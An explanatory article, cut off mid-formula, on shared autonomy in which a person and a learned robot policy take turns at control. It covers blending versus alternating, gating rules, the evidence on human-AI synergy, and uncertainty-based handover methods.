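# Shared autonomy with alternating human and learned-policy control: when hybrid control improves decisions under ambiguity and when it does not

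## What is shared autonomy, and how does taking turns differ from blending commands?

In shared autonomy, a person and a machine both influence the actions of one system in pursuit of one goal. The system may be a car, a powered wheelchair, a drone, a surgical tool or a video game character. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022) surveys 55 examples from six fields. Designers use shared autonomy when a machine alone fails too often and a person alone tires or lacks the precision the job needs. The two can steer at the same moment through blending, which combines the person's and the machine's commands into a weighted mix. They can also take turns, which is called alternating control, so that only one party's command takes effect at any moment.

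### A robot arm and a gamepad

*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Franka robot arm for two table-top tasks, stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. The arm runs on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A person watches through a webcam and uses a gamepad to intervene only when the arm goes wrong. In one version of the system, the arm then follows the gamepad stick alone. When the person lets go, the network resumes from the arm's new position. Each transfer of control is a handover, and a handover from the machine to the person is a takeover.

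The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as where the arm, the cups and the pen are. An observation is the part of the state that one of the parties receives. The network gets pictures from two cameras (one beside the arm, one on its wrist) and readings of the arm's own position, while the person gets the webcam stream. An action here is a set of seven numbers, of which three shift the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions, and a learned policy is one that a machine has acquired by training. In the tests on the real arm, the network produced a batch of eight actions about twice a second, but the control software compared them with the gamepad input fifteen times a second, so the person never had to wait for a batch to finish.

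A reward is a number that scores what follows an action: say, 1 when the pen leaves the cup and 0 otherwise. In reinforcement learning, as Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, set it out, training looks for the policy with the highest expected return

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Zhou and colleagues did no training of this kind for the sharing itself. They left a pretrained policy as it was and changed only what happened to its output. Reward is still useful for judging such a system, because it gives "better decisions" a meaning: one way of dividing control beats another if it yields a higher expected return.

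### One formula for both forms

A single equation covers blending and alternating control:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \alpha\, a_{\text{policy}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{human}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the policy's share of the command. In *Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa let $\alpha$ depend on the current state and call the rule that sets it an arbitration function. The commands can be forces, velocities or positions (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025, *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*). Blending uses values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Alternating control uses only 0 or 1, and the rule, model or person that picks between them is called the gate. On Zhou and colleagues' arm, the gate sets $\alpha$ to 0 if the stick command is larger than 0.001 and to 1 otherwise.

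They also tried two blends. In the plainer one, $\alpha$ is 0.5 while the person pushes the stick and goes back to 1 when the stick is at rest, so even this version switches, between the policy alone and an equal mix. The other sets the weight by how far the two commands agree:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}} ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. If both point the same way, $\alpha$ is about 0.998 and the policy steers. If they are at right angles it is 0.5, and if they are opposed it is about 0.002, which leaves the person in charge. The formula therefore comes close to alternating control whenever the parties clearly agree or clearly clash. The gripper stays outside all this, since it is either open or closed. The person can flip it, and on the real arm the policy then cannot change it back for five seconds.

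Some commands cannot be averaged. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a person who commands "up" and a machine that commands "right" where no diagonal move exists. The paper blends probabilities instead, and treats switching as a special case of blending. With equal weights, the robot goes up half the time and right half the time. Each step carries out one party's command, so for choices like these, blending amounts to alternating control at random.

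Researchers use the term "shared control" inconsistently. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) used "sharing" for a person and computer working on a task at the same time and "trading" for working on it at different times. de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) keep this distinction in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* and complain that many systems labeled "shared control" are in fact traded. Cimolino and Graham count both as shared control and sort them by whether the system combines the two commands or selects one. They classify 42 of the 55 systems as combining and 13 as selecting, though "combine" also includes designs where each party handles a separate part of the job.

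### What each form gives up

Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead, and the person steers 30 degrees left to avoid it while the policy steers 30 degrees right. Either command would clear the obstacle, but with $\alpha$ at 0.5 they average to zero degrees, and the robot drives into it. Unequal weights are less dangerous (with $\alpha$ at 0.9, the robot still turns 24 degrees right), so the risk is greatest when the weights are close to equal.

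Blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* that the set of safe commands in cluttered scenes is not convex, so a straight line between two safe commands can pass through unsafe ones. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, attributes the problem to the blending formula's assumption that the operator and the machine will each do only one thing. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) similarly argues that averaging the operator's command with one "optimal" machine decision leaves no flexibility in how to help.

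Researchers have proposed ways to fix blending. Trautman would have the system weigh many possible futures for the operator, the robot and the obstacles together, and follow the most probable joint combination. He proves this is optimal under a given probability model, but nobody has that model in advance, so designers must approximate it. Guler and colleagues keep the average, then pass it through a filter that enforces a minimum distance from obstacles as a hard constraint. In simulation, and in a virtual-reality study with ten participants, the filter reduced the time spent too close to obstacles without harming task performance. However, a safety filter doesn't help when the two commands cancel out. One of Zhou and colleagues' simulated tasks required a long movement directly opposite to the policy's, and an equal blend helped little.

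Alternating control avoids the bad average because every command that takes effect comes from either the person or the policy, but only if turns last long enough. Switching between "left" and "right" at every step produces nearly the same path as blending, and that path leads into the same obstacle. Alternating control also wastes information, because the machine's sensor data goes unused while the person steers, as does anything the person has noticed while the policy steers.

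Taking turns also requires a person or system to decide when control passes and to whom. Trautman describes a driver who has been reading, looks up, wrongly concludes that the car is about to crash, and jerks the wheel. Pure switching would give the driver full control while the car is moving at speed. Blending would leave the machine some control, and a system that screened out unsafe commands would ignore the jerk and keep driving. Trautman's scenarios are thought experiments without crash data, but this outcome follows directly from setting $\alpha$ to 0 whenever the driver moves the wheel.

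De Winter and colleagues wrote a debate about cars in which one author argued that the driver and the automation should steer together through forces on the wheel, and another argued that they should take turns. They compromised, concluding that taking turns works better in simple surroundings and steering together works better in moderately complex ones. This is more a considered opinion than a finding, since they could name only two experimental papers that had compared the two approaches directly. In a later comparison by Zhou and colleagues, neither approach was consistently better.

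### Who starts a switch

In many systems, the person decides when to hand over control and when to take it back. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes how airline pilots routinely do this. They usually steer both course and altitude themselves at takeoff, may give altitude to the automation in the climb, often hand over both while cruising, and may take either one back for the descent. The robot arm with the gamepad has the same design, but its gate switches control much faster.

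In other systems, the machine starts the switch. Some combat aircraft give a "pull up" warning when a computer predicts a collision with the ground. If the pilot doesn't respond, the computer takes control and flies the avoidance manoeuvre. Cimolino and Graham's survey includes a lane-keeping assistant that discards the driver's steering when it would break lane-keeping limits. A policy can also hand control to the person when its uncertainty passes a threshold.

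A third party can also decide who has control. *Optimizing delegation between human and AI collaborative agents* (2023) proposes a separate learned manager that chooses whether the person or the driving software drives. The manager learns which of them tends to do well in which circumstances, without observing the individual actions of either. *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024) tests a manager of this kind in a simulated driving task, where it steps in when the team enters a condition that the manager's designers have defined as unacceptable. Rigter and colleagues' selector instead assigns a whole attempt at a task to the person or to a controller before the attempt begins.

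The choice of design depends largely on a disagreement about who should decide when control switches. The principle of human-centred automation holds that the person must keep final authority over who does what. Inagaki adds a practical reason: a computer with the power to switch can fail, so the operator would have to watch it constantly. He contrasts this with an argument by William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive aids for pilots, that people need help most when they are overloaded, and are then too busy to request and supervise it. The laboratory experiments that Inagaki reviews have mixed results. In one, participants managed resources more efficiently when they called in the automation themselves. In another, help that participants had to request was less useful when workload could jump without warning, and tired participants requested it less often even when they were supposed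 to. So leaving the switch to the person seems to work least well during sudden trouble and fatigue, when switching matters most.

### Advice is not control

Cimolino and Graham exclude a navigation app that proposes a destination because it does not share control of the car. De Winter and colleagues also exclude warnings and decision support. In the formula, $\alpha$ stays at 0 when a system only gives advice, because the executed action is always the person's, however much the recommendation influenced it.

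Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, which Inagaki reproduces in a simplified version, ranks systems by how much say the person has over the computer's actions. At level 4 the computer suggests an action. At level 5 it carries out the action if the person approves, at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. The collision-avoidance system in airliners is at level 4. It calls out "climb, climb, climb", and the pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, but they may disregard the call if they are sure it is wrong.

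When an automated system warns of danger but leaves the response to humans, their mistakes can be fatal. In 1995, a Boeing 757 was heading for high ground near Cali, Colombia. The pilots reacted to the ground warning at once but forgot that they had earlier extended the speed brake, and the plane crashed. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brake automatically could have prevented the crash.

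The distinction also limits what an experiment can show. Much of the evidence on human–AI teams comes from studies of advice, where people can judge each recommendation before anything happens. When people alternate with a policy, they have to notice, often in mid-movement, that it is going wrong, and then continue from whatever situation it has produced. Studies of advice can therefore show how well people tell good machine output from bad, but not how much a handover hurts performance.

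### From supervisory control to learned policies

Early designers fixed the division of work between people and machines in advance, using lists of what each does better, such as the one Paul Fitts edited in 1951. In 1974, researchers on a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois found that pilot and computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting actions, and began to ask whether tasks could move between the two in flight. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea vehicles covered supervisory control, in which a computer steers from moment to moment while a person sets goals, monitors and sometimes steps in. Work on adjustable autonomy then varied the amount of help according to the user's instructions, the demands of the task or signs of fatigue. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, treated the problem as arbitration between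 two commands, and concluded from a user study that the right mix depends on context, including the robot's confidence in itself and in the user. Systems then began to use learned policies. Rigter and colleagues' controller learned from the person's demonstrations during use, so it needed the person less over time, and by 2026 Zhou and colleagues could add shared control to a general-purpose pretrained model.

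### Three sources of ambiguity

A decision is ambiguous when the decision-maker's observations fit several situations that call for different actions. A policy maps observations to actions, so if two such situations produce the same observations, it must respond to both in the same way and will be wrong in at least one. Choosing at random divides the errors between the situations but doesn't eliminate them. A person has the same limitation, so handing over control helps only if the other party has information that distinguishes the situations.

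Sometimes the system doesn't know the person's goal. For example, if there are two cups on the table and the person pushes the stick forward, they could be reaching for either one. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, call such situations decision points, and give an obstacle that can be passed on either side as another example. Their system learns to give the person more authority at these points, which makes sense because the person knows the goal. Many systems instead infer the goal by keeping a probability for each candidate and updating it with every new input, and some wait to help until one goal is nearly certain.

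In other cases neither party observes the full state. Trautman imagines a remote operator who notices a passage closing while obstacles block the robot's view, and a distracted operator who misses a low obstacle that the robot's laser scanner has detected. A fixed rule about whom to trust handles one case and fails in the other. A system that ignores every human command that looks unsafe would avoid the low obstacle, but it would also reject some good commands. For example, if a crowd is waiting for a lift in a hallway, an operator who hears the lift coming may direct the robot straight ahead, knowing that the crowd is about to clear. The system would ignore that command because the path still looks blocked. If both parties lack the same piece of information, switching control between them cannot provide it.

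In a deceptive setting, the cues point to the wrong action, either because an opponent has arranged them or because of how the environment is built. Suppose the pen was always in the red cup during training, but someone now puts a decoy in the red cup and the pen in the blue one. The policy's observation does not look incomplete, and the policy may confidently move toward the decoy. If it does, a gate that gives the person control only when the policy is uncertain will not do so. Whether a person at the gamepad would do better depends on whether the decoy also looks like a pen through a webcam.

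## When can a team that takes turns beat its better member?

When a person and a policy take turns, every command comes from one of them. The gate that switches control between them adds no skill at the task, so it can raise performance only by giving control to whichever would do better at that moment. That requires the person and the policy to fail in different situations, and the gate to tell those situations apart. The performance gained by choosing well must also exceed the performance lost to handovers.

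### Augmentation and synergy

"Better" can mean two things here. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone. Synergy means that it does better than whichever of the person and the AI is better alone, and negative synergy means that it does worse than that better member. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual definition of synergy in terms of losses, which are scores where lower is better:

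$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{person}},\, L_{\text{AI}}) .$$

Many papers use "complementarity" to mean that a team beats its better member. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that team members who exchange information can reach an answer neither of them proposed, for instance by averaging their estimates. Alternating control can't do this in a single step, but over many steps it can produce a path that neither member would have taken alone.

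Augmentation is much easier to achieve than synergy when the AI is the stronger member. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis on their own, saw the AI's answer, and then made a final decision. Five of the studies used a simulated AI.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
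|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |

The clinicians improved in all seven studies, but only the last three show synergy. In the other four, using the AI's answer every time would have been more accurate.

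### Which arms a study needs

A study can show synergy only if it has three arms, or conditions to compare: human-only, AI-only and team. All seven clinical studies would look like successes without an AI-only arm, and a study without a human-only arm can't show whether the AI helped the person. In a control task, each solo arm has to cover the whole task. Scoring the person only on the moments when the gate handed them control isn't enough, because someone driving alone might never have reached those moments.

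A fourth arm tests the gate by switching control at random times, with as many takeovers as in the team arm and turns of the same length. A team might improve for reasons unrelated to the gate's timing, such as the person tiring less or a takeover freeing a stuck policy. If random timing works equally well, the gate's timing contributes nothing.

The simulated driving study in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* comes close to this design. It compares a simulated human driver alone, driving software alone, a trained manager that chooses between the two, and a manager that chooses between them at random. Both managers choose only when the car breaks a limit, such as the minimum distance to another vehicle, so the random manager randomizes who drives but not when the choice is made.

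When one driver made no perception errors, the trained manager learned to rely on that driver and roughly matched its success rate. When both drivers had defects, the managed team did much better than the better driver alone. In one such team, the human saw poorly at night outside the headlights and the software tended to miss cars of a certain colour. The team's success rate was over 54% higher than the better solo driver's on right turns and over 175% higher on left turns. These relative increases look large partly because the solo drivers often failed. Compared with a random manager, the trained manager raised the success rate by over 110% on right turns and over 187% on left turns. Random choice therefore did worse than the better driver alone, so the gain must have come from the trained manager's choices.

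Experiments with people in step-by-step tasks don't always involve taking turns. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 participants played 16,000 rounds of a wildfire game. At each step, the AI removed some options and the person chose from the rest.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 80% of situations are ordinary and 20% are ambiguous, and that the two parties succeed at these rates:

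| | Ordinary (80%) | Ambiguous (20%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| Person alone | 80% | 75% | 79% |
| Perfect gate | 95% (policy) | 75% (person) | 91% |

The perfect gate recognizes every ambiguous situation and calls the person only then. A real gate misses some ambiguous situations and calls the person in some ordinary ones. Let $h$ be the share of ambiguous situations in which it calls the person, and $f$ the share of ordinary ones. Each correct call raises the chance of success by 35 points (from 40% to 75%), and each false alarm lowers it by 15 (from 95% to 80%). The team's success rate is therefore

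$$0.84 + 0.2h(0.35) - 0.8f(0.15) = 0.84 + 0.07h - 0.12f .$$

The team beats the policy only if $h$ is more than about $1.7f$. False alarms matter this much because ordinary situations are four times as common as ambiguous ones. A gate that calls the person in 80% of ambiguous situations ($h = 0.8$) and 10% of ordinary ones ($f = 0.1$) gives 88.4%, which is 4.4 percentage points better than the policy alone.

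That gate calls the person in 24% of all situations. If the same number of calls were made at random, the team would score 82.8%, less than the policy's 84% alone. Random switching cannot produce synergy in this example, because the team's score is always a weighted average of the policy's 84% and the person's 79%.

Handovers can easily cancel the team's gain. The gain of 4.4 points, spread over 24 takeovers per hundred situations, is about 18 points per takeover. If each handover lowers the chance of success by that much, the team does no better than the policy alone. That threshold is only about half of the person's 35-point advantage in ambiguous situations, because a third of the takeovers are false alarms, which lower the success rate even without a handover penalty.

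Suppose someone arranges the cues so that the policy is confidently wrong in most ambiguous situations. If the gate relies on the policy's confidence, $h$ might fall to 0.1. With $f$ still at 0.1, the team scores 83.5%, slightly below the policy alone even before subtracting any losses from handover. The team still beats the person by 4.5 points, so a study without an AI-only arm would show an improvement.

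Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of the condition on $h$ and $f$ for yes-or-no judgments. If the team always accepts an answer on which both members agree, it achieves synergy exactly when it is right in most of the disagreements where it sides with the person and in most of those where it sides with the AI. If the AI is more accurate overall, only the cases where the team sides with the person need checking. Under alternating control, the team always accepts an agreed command at any single step, because the gate can only choose between the two members' commands. In the worked example, the theorem's condition is that takeovers repair more failures than they cause.

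The knee MRI study shows how a team can miss this condition. When the radiologists disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. They gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. They therefore corrected the AI well when it was wrong but lost far more by rejecting it when it was right, and the other three studies without synergy have the same pattern. The knee MRI counts suggest a different problem from the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues propose, in which a strong AI wears down people's efforts to correct it.

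### Training the policy for the team

Learning to defer is the study of when a model should answer and when it should pass the case to a person. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) proves that for any given model, the best gate, or rule for passing on cases, compares the model's expected loss with the person's on each case and passes on those where the model's is higher by a large enough margin. A gate that uses only the model's uncertainty can pass on the wrong cases, because the person may find them even harder.

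The same paper shows that a model trained to work alone is generally not the best team member. Some of its training goes toward cases that the gate will give to the person anyway. Suppose engineers retrain the policy in the worked example so that it succeeds in 97% of ordinary situations but only 20% of ambiguous ones. Its solo success rate falls from 84% to 81.6%, but with a perfect gate the team's rate rises from 91% to 92.6%. With the imperfect gate the team still gains a little, from 88.4% to 89.0%. But a policy specialized in this way depends more on its gate. If deception reduces $h$ to 0.1, the team scores only 81.3%, compared with 83.5% before retraining.

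Deliberately weakening a policy for solo work makes synergy easier to claim, because a team could easily beat that policy. The AI-only arm should therefore use the best policy available for working alone. Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021) make this comparison in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, using a simulated three-lane road on which driving over grass adds 2 penalty points, hitting a stone adds 4, and coming dangerously close to a car adds 10. The simulated human looks only one step ahead and doesn't recognize cars, while the machine policy doesn't recognize grass. A gate and a machine policy trained together received fewer penalty points than either the human or a machine policy trained to drive alone, with the machine in control about 45% of the time. This is synergy, but the researchers designed the simulation to give the two drivers different blind spots.

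### Errors that both parties make

A gate can't help when both parties would fail. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, express the overlap through the error correlation $\rho$, which is 0 when one party's errors reveal nothing about the other's and grows as the two fail on the same cases. If the parties' error rates are $e_H$ and $e_M$, the chance that both fail is

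$$e_H e_M + \rho\sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_M(1-e_M)} .$$

Another invented pair also scores 84% and 79% alone. If their errors are uncorrelated, both fail in about 3% of cases, so an ideal gate, which always picks a member that would succeed if there is one, could reach about 97%. If the correlation is 0.8, both fail in about 15% of cases, and the ideal gate would reach only 85%, one point above the better member. A small loss in performance from handovers would erase that gain.

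Real gates have to predict who will succeed, so they stop helping at a lower error correlation than a perfect gate would. Guo and colleagues derive a threshold for this correlation, $\rho$, above which no rule based on the two members' answers and confidence can beat the better member. They argue that when errors overlap heavily, the remaining disagreements are mostly cases where both members are close to guessing, so confidence is a poor guide to who is right. In their example, two radiologists who are each 75% accurate might have an error correlation of 0.8 if they trained at the same institution and use the same rules of thumb. Combining their answers would then probably not help, but it could if the correlation were 0.4.

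Their formula for the threshold is exact only for parties that do little better than chance, so it gives no usable cutoff for a competent driver and a good policy. They tested the theory on image labelling by combining answers that people and models had already given, so the test involved no control or handovers.

People who receive advice can reconsider and settle on an answer that neither they nor the AI first gave, which a gate cannot do. In the colorectal study, the clinician's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong in 1,371 judgments, and the clinician still ended up with the right answer in 245 of them. But 173 times, clinicians abandoned a correct answer that the AI shared. An alternating system has no step for reconsidering, so its errors depend more directly on how much the human's and the policy's failures overlap.

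Overlapping information also limits synergy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who uses an AI's output imperfectly, partly by counting shared information twice. If the person and the AI know mostly the same things, a weak AI does more harm than good because the person misuses its output. A very strong AI does better without the person. Synergy is possible only between these extremes, and the range shrinks as the overlap grows. This is a model of advice, but the same concern applies to a policy that learns by imitating the person who will later share control with it. The policy is likely to copy some of that person's mistakes, which switching between the two can't correct.

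### Each party inherits the other's situation

The worked example treats each situation as separate and fixes the share of ambiguous ones at 20%. In continuous control, that share depends on who has been steering. A policy that drives too fast into a crowded junction creates hard situations for itself and for anyone who takes over. If 30% of situations in the example were ambiguous, the policy and the person would each score 78.5% alone. Above 30%, the person would be the better member.

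*Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) notes that work on learning to defer usually studies a single decision about who should answer. When people and machines act in sequence, the choice comes up repeatedly, and the value of involving the other party changes with the state of the task. The party that would act better now is therefore not always the right one to put in charge. *Optimizing delegation between human and AI collaborative agents* expresses the value of giving control to party $d$ in state $s$ as

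$$Q(s,d)=\sum_{a}\pi_d(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}T_d(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,d,s')+\gamma V(s')\big] .$$

Here $\pi_d(a\mid s)$ is the chance that party $d$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $T_d$ is the chance that this leads to state $s'$. The immediate reward is $R$, and $V(s')$ is the best return the team can expect from the new state, discounted by $\gamma$. A party may earn a higher reward now but leave the team in a state with a much lower $V$.

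In one simulation from *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021), a process moves through eight states in 15 steps. One state near the end carries a 5-point penalty, and each of the others earns 1 point. The policy makes its mistakes in earlier states, which still earn points, but those mistakes make the penalized state more likely. A gate based only on the immediate reward calls the expert once the process is already in the penalized state.

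Joshi and colleagues' own gate compares calling the expert now with waiting one more step, and it takes into account that it may call the expert again later. It calls when an immediate handover is sufficiently likely to give the better long-term result, even after a charge for the expert's time. It therefore steps in at the earlier states. Higher values are better in all four of their tests:

| Test | Policy alone | Expert alone | Gate using immediate reward | Gate looking ahead |
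|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-state simulation | −1.80 | 5.49 | 5.58 | 8.03 |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.20 | 34.24 | 36.82 | 36.93 |
| HIV treatment, case I | 5.84 | 14.12 | 9.67 | 14.79 |
| HIV treatment, case II | 3.29 | 5.63 | 4.59 | 8.75 |

In both HIV cases, the short-sighted gate did worse than the expert alone. A gate that looked ahead achieved clear synergy in case II, but in case I its lead over the expert was within the margin of error. Looking ahead made almost no difference for diabetes, where treatments take effect quickly. So the sequence problem matters most when the consequences of a mistake come late.

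These are estimates, and no clinician took over from a machine in any of the tests. The HIV values come from models fitted to the records of about 33,000 patients, with treatment policies standing in for the experts. The comparison also assumes that the expert performs as well right after a handover as at other times.

Straitouri and colleagues drop that assumption in another version of their driving simulation. Here the human recognizes cars in general but misses them at the moment of taking over, and the machine doesn't recognize stones. In one example, a system whose machine policy learned to drive alone gives the human control to avoid a stone, and the inattentive human steers towards a car. A system whose machine policy trained together with the gate keeps the machine in control. Avoiding the stone isn't worth the risk of hitting the car, because the penalty is 4 points for a stone and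 10 for a car, but a gate based only on who is better at avoiding stones would still switch to the human.

A gate can also take the cost of switching into account directly. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, minimize a total cost over a drive of $L$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\big(C^{\text{road}}_t + C^{\text{control}}_t + C^{\text{switch}}_t\big) .$$

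The first term is the cost of what happens on the road at step $t$, the second is the cost of having that step's driver in control, and the third is the cost of switching from the previous driver. In the paper's simulation, the machine drives better in light traffic and the human drives better in heavy traffic. The algorithm learns to give the human control when traffic builds up, and does so more often when human control and switching have no cost. The gate must take into account who is already driving, because keeping the same driver avoids the switching cost. The method assumes that switching does not change how either driver behaves, which is often untrue of people, according to the paper.

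Allowing only one handover simplifies the problem. In *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a learned policy acts until a stopping time, then an expert finishes the task. The method keeps the policy's behaviour close to the expert's before the handover, so the expert should take over in a familiar situation. The paper proves bounds on how much worse the combined run can be than the expert alone. These limit the harm from a bad handover, but they don't show that the team can beat its better member.

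The person's condition also changes during a sequence. *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (Costen, Rigter and colleagues, 2022) simulates a drone that needs good photographs at four places. An alert person takes a good photo 90% of the time, a tired person 30%, and the software 60%. The person should therefore have control when alert but not when tired, but the gate can't observe fatigue directly and has to infer it from the results. If the gate's initial estimate is a 90% chance that the person is alert, one bad photo lowers this to 56%, and a second lowers it to 16% (ignoring any further tiring between photos). In the simulations, a gate that updated its estimate in this way used less fuel than one that assumed fatigue would set in after a fixed number of tasks. Each turn at the controls can also tire the person, so giving them control now may make them perform worse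 later.

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) mathematically models a person whose later skill depends on whether they work independently now or let the AI lead. Over 30 cases, a forward-looking plan earned 0.351 more reward than always choosing the option with the higher immediate reward. It earned only 0.008 more than the best schedule fixed in advance, so nearly all of the benefit came from planning for the person's learning rather than adjusting to their progress along the way.

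## How does a system decide who should steer?

A gate has to infer which party would do better next from something it can measure, such as disagreement between neural networks, the robot's progress, or the person's recent results. All the systems in this section share control rather than give advice, but in most of the tests a computer program simulated the person.

### Uncertainty gates

The best-known uncertainty gates come from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert. A policy trained only on the expert's demonstrations makes small errors and drifts into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to copy. An algorithm called DAgger addresses this by letting the policy steer some of the time, recording what the expert would have done in the states it reaches, and retraining on the larger dataset. The simplest version chooses at random who steers at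 each step, with the expert's chance shrinking each round, so it sometimes carries out a dangerous command from the policy.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, replaced the coin with two tests. They train an ensemble, which is a set of neural networks that learn the same task separately. The policy steers only if

$$\lVert \bar a_{\text{policy}} - a_{\text{expert}}\rVert^2 \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2 \le \chi ,$$

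where $\bar a_{\text{policy}}$ is the networks' average command, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their commands, and the designer chooses the limits $\tau$ and $\chi$. The first test measures discrepancy from the expert and the second measures doubt.

Discrepancy alone is a poor guide because its importance depends on where the robot is. A large deviation from the expert's command is harmless in open space, but a small one can cause a crash next to a wall. Any single limit is therefore too strict in some places and too loose in others. Doubt is a rough measure of closeness to danger, assuming that experts avoid dangerous states, which makes unfamiliar states more likely to be dangerous. Menda and colleagues compared the two tests on a simulated pendulum, with a control formula rather than a person as the expert, and let the policy steer in the same share of states under each. The doubt test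 let it steer near familiar states, while the discrepancy test also let it steer in scattered states where it happened to agree with the expert.

The discrepancy test is awkward for shared autonomy because it requires the expert's command just when the policy is about to steer, so a person would have to keep working the controls while the policy steered.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, use discrepancy only for handing control back, when the person is steering anyway. To call the person, their gate relies on novelty, which is again disagreement within an ensemble, and on risk. They added risk because some familiar states are still difficult, such as the last few centimetres when a robot brings a fork to someone's mouth. A second network estimates the policy's discounted chance of finishing the task from the current state, and risk is 1 minus that estimate. The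 rule is:

- Call the person if novelty exceeds its limit or risk exceeds $r_{\text{call}}$.
- Return control to the policy if discrepancy is below its limit and risk is below $r_{\text{back}}$, where $r_{\text{back}} < r_{\text{call}}$.

The gap between the two risk limits keeps control from switching back and forth when risk hovers around one value. Engineers call this hysteresis, and thermostats use it too. Frequent switching adds to the burden on the person, which Hoque and colleagues measure as the number of takeovers multiplied by the sum of the switching delay and the length of a takeover. If the switching delay is 10 time steps, ten takeovers of 5 steps give a burden of 150, while two takeovers of 25 steps give 70, although the person steers for 50 steps in both cases.

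The person indirectly sets the limits for calling for help by choosing a budget, such as help in 10% of time steps. The algorithm then sets the novelty limit and $r_{\text{call}}$ each at the value that only 10% of earlier states exceeded. The budget doesn't affect the limits for returning control. The risk limit, $r_{\text{back}}$, is the median risk of earlier states, and the discrepancy limit is the average discrepancy in states where the person steered. Since either test can trigger a call, the real share could approach 20% if the two tests pick out different states. The budget also doesn't reflect how often the policy fails, so a good policy may call for help in harmless states, and a bad policy may need help far more often than the budget allows.

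In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. This gate raised the robots' performance by 80% and the people's performance on the concentration task by 58% compared with the next best algorithm. That is good evidence that the choice of gate matters, though comparing gates can't show synergy.

A later method, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), combines the signals differently, raising an alarm only if the observation is unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions are uncertain. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms but causes the method to miss more failures. In the worked example above, it lowers both $f$ and $h$, so whether it helps depends on how common ordinary situations are. The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to set its limits from a small set of successful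 runs so that a new successful run would rarely exceed them. It needs no recordings of failures, but the guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the old ones.

Low doubt shows only that the networks agree. They usually learn from the same demonstrations, so they can agree on a wrong action, and an opponent can exploit this.

### Doubt about the goal and doubt about the policy's ability

Uncertainty about what the person wants calls for a different response than uncertainty about whether the policy can do it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) separates the two. The policy proposes several actions, and a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, assesses which predicted outcomes fit the request. If several seem to fit, the request is ambiguous and the robot asks the user a question. If the policy can't do the task, the system asks for retraining instead, because clarifying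 the request wouldn't help.

Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, show how much damage it can do to confuse the two. Their robot arm blends commands instead of alternating, but it has to answer the same question about how far to trust the policy. The policy's weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[5(c_{\text{goal}}\,c_{\text{ability}}-0.4)-d]}} ,$$

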